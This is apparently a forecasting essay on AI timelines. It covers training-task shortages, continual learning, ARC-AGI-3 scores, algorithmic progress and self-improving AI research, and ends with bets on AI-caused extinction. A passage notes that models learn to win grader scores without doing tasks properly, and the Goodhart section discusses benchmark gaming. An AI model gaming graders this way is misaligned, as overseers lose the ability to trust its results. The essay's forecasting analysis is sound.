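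Money doesn't look like the main limit. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, enough to buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each. By comparison, OpenAI expected to spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. The number of tasks also doesn't have to grow as fast as compute. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI finding that the transcripts of models' attempts were growing fivefold in length each year, so each task was using more compute.

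High-quality training data is harder to buy. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. Models often learn to get high scores from graders without doing the task properly, and preventing this takes many rounds of testing. Contractors may also use chatbots to do the work they were hired for.

Long tasks make this worse. To be sure that a month-long task is possible, a developer may have to pay someone to do it. At $100 an hour, that is $16,700 for one task and $1.7 billion for 100,000. A large AI company could afford this, but it would also have to wait a month for each solution and find people who could judge the results. Good graders are scarcest for tasks without a clean test, such as advising a client or choosing a research project. In METR's November results, models did worse on this kind of work. A shortage of tasks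 would therefore probably not stop progress in software or mathematics, but it could leave AI unable to do much office work.

### Learning on the job

People learn from far less text than models do. Someone who reads or hears 30,000 words a day has taken in about 270 million tokens by age 20. By the rule of thumb, a model trained with Grok 4's compute needs 150,000 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since people also learn by seeing and touching things, and are born with brains that evolution has shaped. A developer also pays for the extra training only once, because it can copy the trained model into every job.

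The more serious objection is that ordinary language models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A new accountant gets much better at her work over six months as she finds out which clients pay late, how her manager likes the reports, and which figures in the old ledger are wrong. No dataset contains these things, because nobody wrote them down. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed once its developer releases it, so on its own it would start every day knowing no more about the job than it did on the first. If most remote jobs depend on this sort of learning, no amount of text or practice beforehand will let AI take them over.

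One reply is that the model can keep everything in its context window. An employee who handles 20,000 words a day gets through about six million tokens in a working year, roughly 12 times the length of the transcripts that Mechanize described. If the amount of text models can work with grows fivefold a year, it would reach that length in about a year and a half. But a model with the text available may still fail to learn from it. In 2025 Epoch AI noted that models could skim long documents quickly but struggled to use them on hard problems.

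Models can also write notes and look them up later. That works for a client's payment record, but notes may not capture the judgement that comes from handling a hundred difficult clients. A third possibility is to train models on so many different tools and workplaces that picking up a new one becomes routine. Developers can also turn customers' work into new training tasks, as the coding company Cursor can, and release an improved model every few months. The model would learn slowly by human standards, but every copy would benefit.

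Some people who expect compute to keep growing still doubt that it will be enough. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum post, expects that by 2029 to 2031 there will be models with 100 to 400 times the compute of the best ones in use when it was written. It says these models could plausibly fall short even with a substitute for continual learning.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two set-ups

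The best public evidence on learning in unfamiliar settings is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no preparation solved every game.

An AI's ARC-AGI-3 score on each level is (human moves ÷ AI moves)², with a maximum of 100%, so an AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%. The human move count came from the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

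ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. In its Standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. In the Provider Adapter set-up, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the earlier part of the game when the record gets too long.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Standard | With reasoning kept and summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | |
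| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that this mixes the two set-ups. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for one summer. Sol's 38.3%, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, is less certain. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls the improvement a tripling, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

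The difference between the set-ups supports the view that memory is much of the problem. Astra scored 96.7% with the memory features on and reasoning effort off, but 62.7% in the Standard set-up with maximum effort. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, considers such features fair if every customer can use them and nobody built them for this test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model with these features needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer moves even after AI could finish the games.

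Some of the progress may come from training on similar puzzles, which developers could do once the format was public. Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a Witness game that combined rules in an unusual way, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That report has no Witness result for Astra, so similar training could have inflated Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score too.

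ARC Prize says that the games are far simpler than the real world and that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike the accountant's job. It is now hard to argue that AI can't learn something unfamiliar from a little experience, but the games don't show whether it can keep getting better at one job for six months. A better test of that would compare the same AI's work at one company on its first day and after half a year.

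### How far the dates move

If new text runs out in mid-2028 and nothing replaces it, developers can use extra compute only to make models larger. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the shortage of text would then account for 54% of the loss that training could still remove, and the model's limited size for the other 46%. Even an infinitely large model would remove only that 46%, about as much as 50 times more compute would remove with enough text.

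The next table applies this to the previous section's example, in which compute grows 5x a year and algorithms become 3x more efficient.

| Years needed from December 2026 | Enough text | No new text after mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | December 2029 | March 2030 |
| 4 | December 2030 | October 2031 |
| 5 | December 2031 | Autumn 2033 |

In this example, a shortage of text pushes the four-year forecast back by about ten months, which is still within the two-to-six-year range. The delay could be longer if very large models overfit, but the example is fairly pessimistic because it leaves out images, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

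A shortage of good reinforcement learning tasks could cause a longer delay, because reinforcement learning seems to be why time horizons began doubling every four months instead of seven. If tasks ran short at the end of 2027 and the doubling time went back to seven months, the work-year milestone on METR's tasks would move from April 2029 to April 2030. On real work, it would move from the end of 2030 to the spring of 2033, just outside the two-to-six-year window.

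The possibility of a task shortage has little effect on the overall probability. If real work lags behind METR's trend, a shortage might reduce the chance of reaching the remote-work milestone by December 2032 from 55% to 35%. If the chance of such a shortage is one in four, the overall estimate of 45% falls by about one point.

Doubts about learning on the job matter more, because they concern whether the trend will carry over to ordinary work at all. Someone convinced by them might shift 20 of the 40 points of weight from the case where real work follows some years behind to the case where the trend slows sharply or never carries over. That would lower the chance of AI that can do nearly all remote work by December 2032 from 45% to about 41%. Shifting all 40 points would lower it to about 36%.

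## Whether better software could make up for slower scaling

If growth in training compute fell from 5x to 2x a year, algorithms would have to improve by an extra factor of 2.5 each year to keep effective compute growing at the old rate. The common estimate is that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so they would have to become 7.5 times as efficient, which is about 1.8 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. AI companies probably can't hire enough people for that, so AI would have to do much of the research.

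### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by choosing a fixed result and estimating how much compute a model needed to reach it in different years. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that matching the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, took about 700 times less compute in 2026 than in 2019, or about 2.5 times less each year.

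Developers rarely retrain an old model with new methods, so most estimates of algorithmic progress are indirect. Researchers fit a scaling law to many models and credit algorithms with whatever improvement the growth in compute doesn't explain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used this method in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They found that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved pretraining as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, or about 3x a year. They warned that they had not directly observed gains that large.

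Other estimates differ a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found slower progress, especially in small models, while Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for Epoch AI is much faster. The last two columns show how much faster algorithms would have to improve to offset slower growth in compute.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Gain needed | Speed-up |
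|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of small models | 1.5x | 3.8x | 3.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5x | 6.3x | 2.0 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3x | 7.5x | 1.8 times |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All of training | 3.5x | 8.8x | 1.7 times |
| Anson Ho | All of training | 10x | 25x | 1.4 times |

The higher estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from what developers do after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, which has improved quickly. They also depend on guesses about compute, because companies have published little about it since 2024. If a developer used three times as much compute as outsiders assume, they will mistake the effect of the extra compute for better algorithms.

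A more serious problem is that many improvements work well only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues compared modern language models with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tiny training run, all the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. At the scale of 2023's largest models, they estimated a gain of about 3,360x. Switching to Transformers contributed a factor of roughly 350, rebalancing model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended contributed another factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6.

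Better algorithms have depended partly on growing compute, and might not come as fast without it. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which algorithms can multiply the value of compute only up to a limit set by the amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, AI would stop improving once it reached that limit, even if researchers kept inventing algorithms. The truth is probably less extreme, but the 3x figure comes from years of fast scaling, and a forecaster shouldn't assume it would hold through several years without scaling.

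### The feedback argument

AI that can do AI research adds to the total research effort, which leads to better algorithms. These make AI more capable or let a company run more copies of it on the same chips, which adds to the research effort again. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought guesses that fewer than a hundred top researchers produce the biggest innovations today. A company with AI as good as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies.

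But new ideas also get harder to find. The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithmic progress, r equals λ/β, where λ is the benefit of extra effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. If r is greater than one, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, so progress accelerates without any new chips. If r is less than one, each doubling takes longer. The next table assumes that β is 1, so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last, and that the first doubling takes six months.

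| r | Each doubling takes | 32 times as efficient | 1,000 times | A million times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 3.4 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| 1.0 | The same time | 2.5 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 13% less time | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |

These cases would be hard to tell apart at first, because the first two doublings take 11 months when r is 1.2 and 13 months when it is 0.8. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which AI development can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying, so a year of rapid gains doesn't show which case we are in.

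The best available estimate of r is almost exactly one. Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, both of which they put at about 3x a year. All the uncertainty about algorithmic progress carries over to r. With the same growth in effort, efficiency growth of 2.5x a year would make r about 0.8, and Anson Ho's figure of 10x would make it 2.1. People who disagree about an intelligence explosion may therefore disagree mostly about how to measure past progress.

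Even with r above one, the table's last column is hard to believe. When r is 1.2, the twentieth doubling takes 13 days, but a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from most new algorithms. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) stresses this "generation time", the time needed to go around the loop once, and argues that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never runs away. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so its generation time may already be only a month or two.

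### Too many researchers, too few chips

The main objection is that researchers also need compute for experiments. OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even if it had stopped training models for release, it could have run only about 11% more experiments. A million AI researchers sharing those chips would spend most of their time waiting.

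How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that ease with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below one, the scarcer input limits output, however much of the other there is. In this example, people's work and compute start out equally important, and the amount of compute stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
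|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x the research effort | 2.0x | 2.0x |
| 0.8 | 2.7x | 5.3x | 11x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | 100x |
| 2 | 4.3x | 30x | 2,550x |

Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues) tried to infer it from how AI companies responded to changes in the price of labour relative to compute, but their results were inconclusive. One difficulty is that researchers don't know whether experiments have to get bigger as the leading models do. If a method helps only in very large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, small experiments won't show that it works.

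People who expect a software explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments each year. Better researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from each one. I find the first reply convincing for work on small models but much weaker for work on the largest ones, where developers have tended to use any saved compute to train something bigger. The second depends on AI having good judgement about research, which is where it has been weakest.

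As an easy way to learn more, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would still be guesses, but the managers would at least know what was slowing their teams down.

### How much AI research AI did in 2026

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a short instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in this way in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large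 parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method for this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. The share of work AI leads is also a poor guide to speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and nothing else changed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Claude also produced so much code that human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

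OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. The human direction probably matters a lot, because in October OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. The company aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

Independent tests have produced less favorable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents unpublished research questions from two machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results, though two papers are a tiny sample. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a study of four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses both in choosing what to do and in doing it.

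Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a similar weakness in Claude, which can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but does much worse at choosing goals. Claude may be improving at smaller decisions. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. But picking the next step in a project is still much easier than deciding which project is worth a year of work.

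### Whether progress sped up

METR's report on Anthropic is better evidence about the feedback loop because it measured how fast the models improved. METR thinks the speed-up compared with March 2024 to October 2025 could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80% of it to AI, though it considers that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress may have been unusually slow during the comparison period, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The benchmarks also consist mainly of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may have improved less on other work.

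Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up had been below 2x. thezvi gives them as at least 1.5x when Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and about 1.7x for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher, partly because it included unreleased models. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his full reply).

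Since METR ruled out faster growth in compute, better software, including better training data, must explain most of any real acceleration. Suppose effective compute had been growing 15x a year, with 5x from compute and 3x from algorithms, and that the benchmark index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. If the index then rose 1.9 times as fast, effective compute would be growing about 170x a year. With compute still supplying 5x, software would supply 34x, far more than the 7.5x needed to offset the slowdown in compute. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.3 times as fast, software would supply 6.8x, just short of what is needed.

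At face value, better software at Anthropic could already roughly make up for much slower scaling. But Anthropic made its software gains while its compute was growing about 4x a year. If σ is low, the same researchers and the same AI would find fewer improvements with fewer new chips.

The evidence fits more than one value of σ. If AI made Anthropic's staff 12 times as productive, as staff told METR, and σ were 0.5, research effort would have risen to 1.85 times its original level. That is close to METR's estimate, and even infinitely many AI researchers could raise effort to only twice the original level. But if staff were 3.6 times as productive and σ were 1, research effort would have risen to 1.9 times its original level and could still rise much further.

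METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, which favours the second reading. However, it had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. The staff figure is also inconclusive. METR (2026) regarded the new polls as very weak evidence, and had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

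### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They multiply r by the gain in research effort from each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index, and by the number of points gained when software efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). If the product is greater than one, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

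With r equal to 1 and a gain of 6.5 points, the loop sustains itself only if each point adds at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive over that period, as they reported in a survey, each point added about 9%, which is too little to sustain the loop. The real figure was probably lower still, because the authors consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate.

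This calculation is very rough. The fourfold gain comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. If r were 2.1, each point would have to add only about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. The average could also hide a recent change. In October, staff reported twice as large a productivity gain with the best internal model as with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. That works out to at least 15% per point if the newer model scored less than five points higher, or about 7% if it scored ten points higher.

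Naam doubts that an intelligence explosion has begun. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat. That now seems too strong, since OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled between March and October. But he has a point about reliability, because those figures imply that the 80% horizon (the length of task completed 80% of the time) hardly changed.

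In a small 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the company achieved nearly half of that increase in a year.

An acceleration could also stop early. Suppose training a model has two equally expensive steps, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and making that step even cheaper saves almost nothing more. Cunningham and colleagues call accelerations that stop early "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making existing models run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

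The gains may also be limited to areas where AI can easily check its own work. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research need not lead quickly to AI that is superhuman at everything. An AI could become extremely good at raising benchmark scores, and even at improving the algorithms that raise them, without getting much better at negotiating a contract. That would be a kind of intelligence explosion, but it would not fulfil a forecast that AI can do 99% of remote jobs.

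### Missing ideas

More researchers and more chips may not help much if the field lacks some basic ideas. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search over a very long time, and that people have found only a few of them. On this view, AI's success at familiar tasks is poor evidence that it has the rest. Tsvi points out that AI is weak at truly new problems and needs much more data than a person does.

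Abram Demski, on the other side of the debate, agreed with much of this, though he put the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at about 50%. He had discussed category theory, a branch of mathematics, with a language model and found no mistakes in its explanations, but it made basic errors when he asked it to use the theory in a slightly new way. Tsvi asked why anyone should expect the list of tasks AI can do to keep growing until it includes truly original work.

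Demski answered that developers had already changed their methods twice when the old ones were running into limits, first by training models on human feedback and then by training them to reason through problems with checkable answers. A researcher whose new idea fails can try another, so developers can deal with AI's weaknesses one at a time. To start an intelligence explosion, AI only needs to be good enough at AI research to help find whatever abilities it still lacks.

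I think Tsvi is right that the trend alone doesn't justify the conclusion, because a model could improve at every task people know how to test and still lack something nobody has thought of. Some of the examples are out of date, though. Demski complained that language models couldn't prove new theorems without cheating, and OpenAI now claims that its models have solved a famous open problem in mathematics. But solving a problem that mathematicians have already stated precisely is different from having the idea for a new kind of AI. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

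The history of algorithms also lends Tsvi's view some support. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the efficiency gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If progress depends on rare inventions like that, the smooth average of 3x a year is little help in predicting when the next one will come.

Even if transformative AI requires an idea that no one has had yet, faster research should lead to it sooner. Suppose people would need 20 years on average to find the idea, with the same chance of success each year. They would have a 26% chance of finding it within six years. If AI doubled the speed of the whole search, that chance would rise to 45%. If AI sped up only the coding and the experiments while people still had to think of the idea, the chance might barely rise.

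### What this does to the odds

The earlier estimate for AI that can do nearly all remote work gave 30% weight to the case where AI keeps speeding up its own development. That still seems reasonable to me, given one company's mostly redacted evidence on one side and an r close to one on the other. Someone more convinced by the feedback argument might raise the weight to 50%, taking the difference from the case where real work lags some years behind METR's trend. Someone more convinced by the objections might lower it to 10% and add the difference to that case.

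| Weight on AI speeding up its own development | Trend estimate for December 2028 | Trend estimate for December 2032 | Overall estimate for December 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 45% | 42% |
| 30% | 23% | 52% | 45% |
| 50% | 33% | 59% | 49% |

The trend estimate for 2028 more than doubles from the first row to the last, while the overall estimate for 2032 rises by only seven points. Two people who disagree about self-improving AI therefore have much more to bet on with a 2028 deadline than a 2032 one.

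## Betting when one side expects money to lose its use

Even when both sides agree on an event and a deadline, an ordinary bet pays the short side only after the AI has arrived. By then she may be dead, so rich that another $1,000 makes no difference, or unable to collect because the banks and courts have stopped working. If she loses, she has to pay while she still needs money for ordinary bills. The long side is better placed because he wins exactly when money still works as usual.

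### The break-even rule

Let p be the short side's probability for the event, and v the value to her of a dollar she wins, compared with an ordinary dollar today. At odds of k:1 she risks $1 to win $k. Her expected gain is pkv and her expected loss is 1 − p, so she should accept if

k ≥ (1 − p)/(pv)

If p is 50% and v is 0.2, she needs odds of 0.5/(0.5 × 0.2), or 5:1, to bet on something she considers as likely as not. Her v could easily be that low. For example, it is 0.2 if she has an 80% chance of being alive, a 50% chance of collecting if she is, and money is half as useful to her as it is now.

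| Value of a won dollar (v) | Odds she needs if p is 50% | Odds she needs if p is 25% | Lowest p at which she should accept even money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:1 | 3:1 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 1.25:1 | 3.75:1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 2:1 | 6:1 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 5:1 | 15:1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 20:1 | 60:1 | 95% |

A long side who gives the event a 10% chance can offer odds of up to 0.9/0.1, or 9:1. The short side with a p of 50% and a v of 0.2 needs at least 5:1, so they can agree on any odds between 5:1 and 9:1. If her p were 25%, she would need at least 15:1 and they couldn't bet, even though she would still think the event two and a half times as likely as he does.

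He can offer higher odds if he also expects money to matter less to him after the event. If a dollar paid then is worth only half as much to him as an ordinary dollar, his limit doubles to 18:1. When both sides discount the money equally, the discounts cancel, and some odds suit both whenever her probability is higher than his. So two people who expect everybody to be rich can still bet, but at higher odds. A bet is harder to arrange when the person with short timelines expects AI to kill her and the other person expects it to leave his life much as it was.

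### What a refusal shows

People who reject short timelines often offer an even-money bet and draw conclusions when nobody accepts. By the rule above, a refusal shows only that the person's p is below 1/(1 + v). If her v is 0.2, that threshold is 83%, so she could think transformative AI twice as likely as not and still be right to refuse. If she expects to be dead if she wins, her v is zero and her refusal is no evidence of what her timeline is.

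Refusing to bet does count against someone who claims to be 90% sure and also expects money to stay useful. Asking what odds she would accept is more informative. If she names 5:1, the long side learns something about p and v together, and he can ask about v separately. If she won't bet on any terms, she may just dislike gambling, but her forecast deserves less trust than one somebody is willing to risk money on.

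The forum post *You can't really bet on doom* gives other reasons to refuse such bets. Someone who expects a catastrophe between 2028 and 2030 could lose her bet during two years of record growth, then die in the catastrophe in 2032. She can also lose the trust of the officials and funders she is trying to persuade if she handles her money oddly.

The post recounts a story from the psychologist Paul Bloom about a computer scientist who gave AI a 99% chance of wiping out humanity within about ten years, but avoided saying whether he was saving for retirement. A reader replied that someone who gives the universe a 95% chance of vanishing still needs savings for the other 5%, though presumably smaller ones. The post adds that even people with a fatal diagnosis change their non-medical spending surprisingly little. Saving for retirement as usual is therefore weak evidence about what someone believes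 about AI.

### Caplan and Yudkowsky

An upfront bet avoids most of the problem by reversing the order of payment. The side that expects longer timelines pays at once, and the side that expects shorter ones repays a larger sum later if the event hasn't happened.

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. He would also technically win if someone deliberately used an obedient AI to end the world, though he noted that he couldn't collect.

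Doubling money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year. Caplan therefore saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates (interest after inflation) would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked how the deal differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He concluded that the only real difference was the public debate.

The terms are weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought extinction was. If he discounted future payments at 2% a year, he would break even with a 35% chance of extinction by 2030. At 5%, he would break even with a 6% chance. He said in the comments that the bet did not necessarily express a strong view. He had just lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, while Caplan kept winning, and he half-jokingly wanted Caplan's record on the side of the world surviving.

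Another reader there described a bet that separates the arrival of AI from extinction. He paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. Ignoring interest, the bet is a good deal for Yudkowsky if he puts the chance of both happening below 1%. It doesn't show when he expects the AI to arrive.

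In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet with the same deadline. He paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn will owe him an inflation-adjusted $500. Because less than four years remained, this is a real return of at least 19% a year. Caplan argued that people who believe AI will soon end the world should borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and said he had never met one who claimed to be doing so. But borrowing that much requires a willing lender, and many of these people would rather spend their time and money trying to prevent the catastrophe.

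### Grilo and Colbourn

Colbourn had already made a much larger bet. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Vasco Grilo says he used to donate mostly to AI safety but came to prefer animal welfare charities. He put the yearly risk of human extinction at about one in ten million. Colbourn expected AGI within five years and thought it had a roughly 90% chance of leading to doom.

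Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI in 2024. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or a charity Grilo chooses in January 2028.

Grilo compared this with leaving the money in a global share fund, assuming the 5% average real return that shares earned from 1900 to 2022. Over the 3.67 years of the bet, each euro would grow to €1.20 (1.05^3.67). The bet repays €2 per euro, so he comes out ahead if he expects to receive at least 60% (1.20/2) of what Colbourn would owe, and he expected to receive 90%.

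On that estimate he expects €18,000 back for his €10,000, and he counts the €8,000 difference as extra money for charity. The gain over the share fund is about €6,000, because the €10,000 would have grown to €12,000 there. Since he considers extinction so unlikely, nearly all his risk is counterparty risk, the chance that the loser does not pay.

The bet looks close to fair for Colbourn if he gives extinction by January 2028 a 50% chance, because he receives €10,000 and has an even chance of owing €20,000. His median date was slightly later, so by Grilo's calculation he expected to lose a little. He said he would have preferred a five-year term but accepted the shorter one to get the bet made.

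### Would a loan have been cheaper?

Zach Stein-Perlman commented that Colbourn could have done better than the bet by borrowing €10,000, giving it to PauseAI and paying back about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn wouldn't have to pay under either the bet or the loan if everyone died, so his probability of extinction doesn't affect the choice between them. He should take whichever would require him to pay less if the world survives.

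Doubling in 3.67 years is equivalent to a real interest rate of 21% a year. Colbourn said banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, but he could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, though the rate might rise above 15%. At 10% and 15%, with inflation at 3%, he would repay about €12,700 and €15,000 in real terms, compared with €20,000 for the bet.

Grilo could have accepted a lower price. The next table gives the least he needs for each euro, depending on how likely he thinks Colbourn is to repay.

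| Chance of repayment | Repayment needed per €1 | Real interest rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €1.20 | 5% |
| 90% | €1.33 | 8% |
| 75% | €1.59 | 14% |
| 60% | €1.99 | 21% |

At Grilo's 90%, a deal can beat borrowing only if Colbourn's real borrowing cost is above about 8% a year. A crypto loan at 10% costs about 7% after inflation, so no repayment amount would have made a deal better for both men than that loan. If the loan's rate had been 15%, a repayment between €13,300 and €15,000 could have suited both.

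The objection is right about the price Colbourn agreed to, but the comparison is a little harsh because the crypto lender can sell the collateral if its price falls, while Grilo asked for none. An unsecured loan to somebody without a regular income would probably have cost more than 10%.

Colbourn gave two other reasons for accepting. He thought money would do far more good at PauseAI in 2024 than twice as much in 2028, and he wanted to show publicly that he took the risk seriously. A loan would have supplied the money just as early, so only the second reason could justify the roughly €5,000 to €7,000 more that the bet cost him, and only if the publicity was worth that much. The post did attract much discussion, including offers of similar bets of up to six figures. But Colbourn had hoped to bet against someone who dismissed the danger entirely, and most of the offers came from people who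 already took it seriously.

One critic objected that people who accept bad terms to promote a cause make it harder to tell what they believe. Nobody could have worked out Colbourn's probabilities from the terms, but he had stated them separately.

### Security and trust

Making the bettor with short timelines set the repayment aside would address counterparty risk, but it may also make the bet pointless for her. Commenters on Grilo's post say Yudkowsky made this objection to a similar offer.

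Suppose she has €20,000 and wants to spend €10,000 on preventing a catastrophe. She can spend half of her own money and keep the rest, or she can lock up all €20,000, receive €10,000 from the long side and spend that. Either way, she spends €10,000 now. If the world survives, she still has €10,000 if she used her own money, and nothing if she took the bet. If the world ends, only using her own money would have left her free to spend the other €10,000 beforehand. So she should refuse the bet whatever she believes about AI.

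Colbourn answered that some of the locked-up money would come back to him. Cryptocurrency collateral has to be worth much more than the debt, in case its price falls, and he would recover the excess. He also planned to keep about half his money for the long term, because he thought there was an even chance of the world lasting that long. This makes the lock-up less of a drawback for him, but he still couldn't use the excess while it was locked up, and he would gain nothing from the part he handed over.

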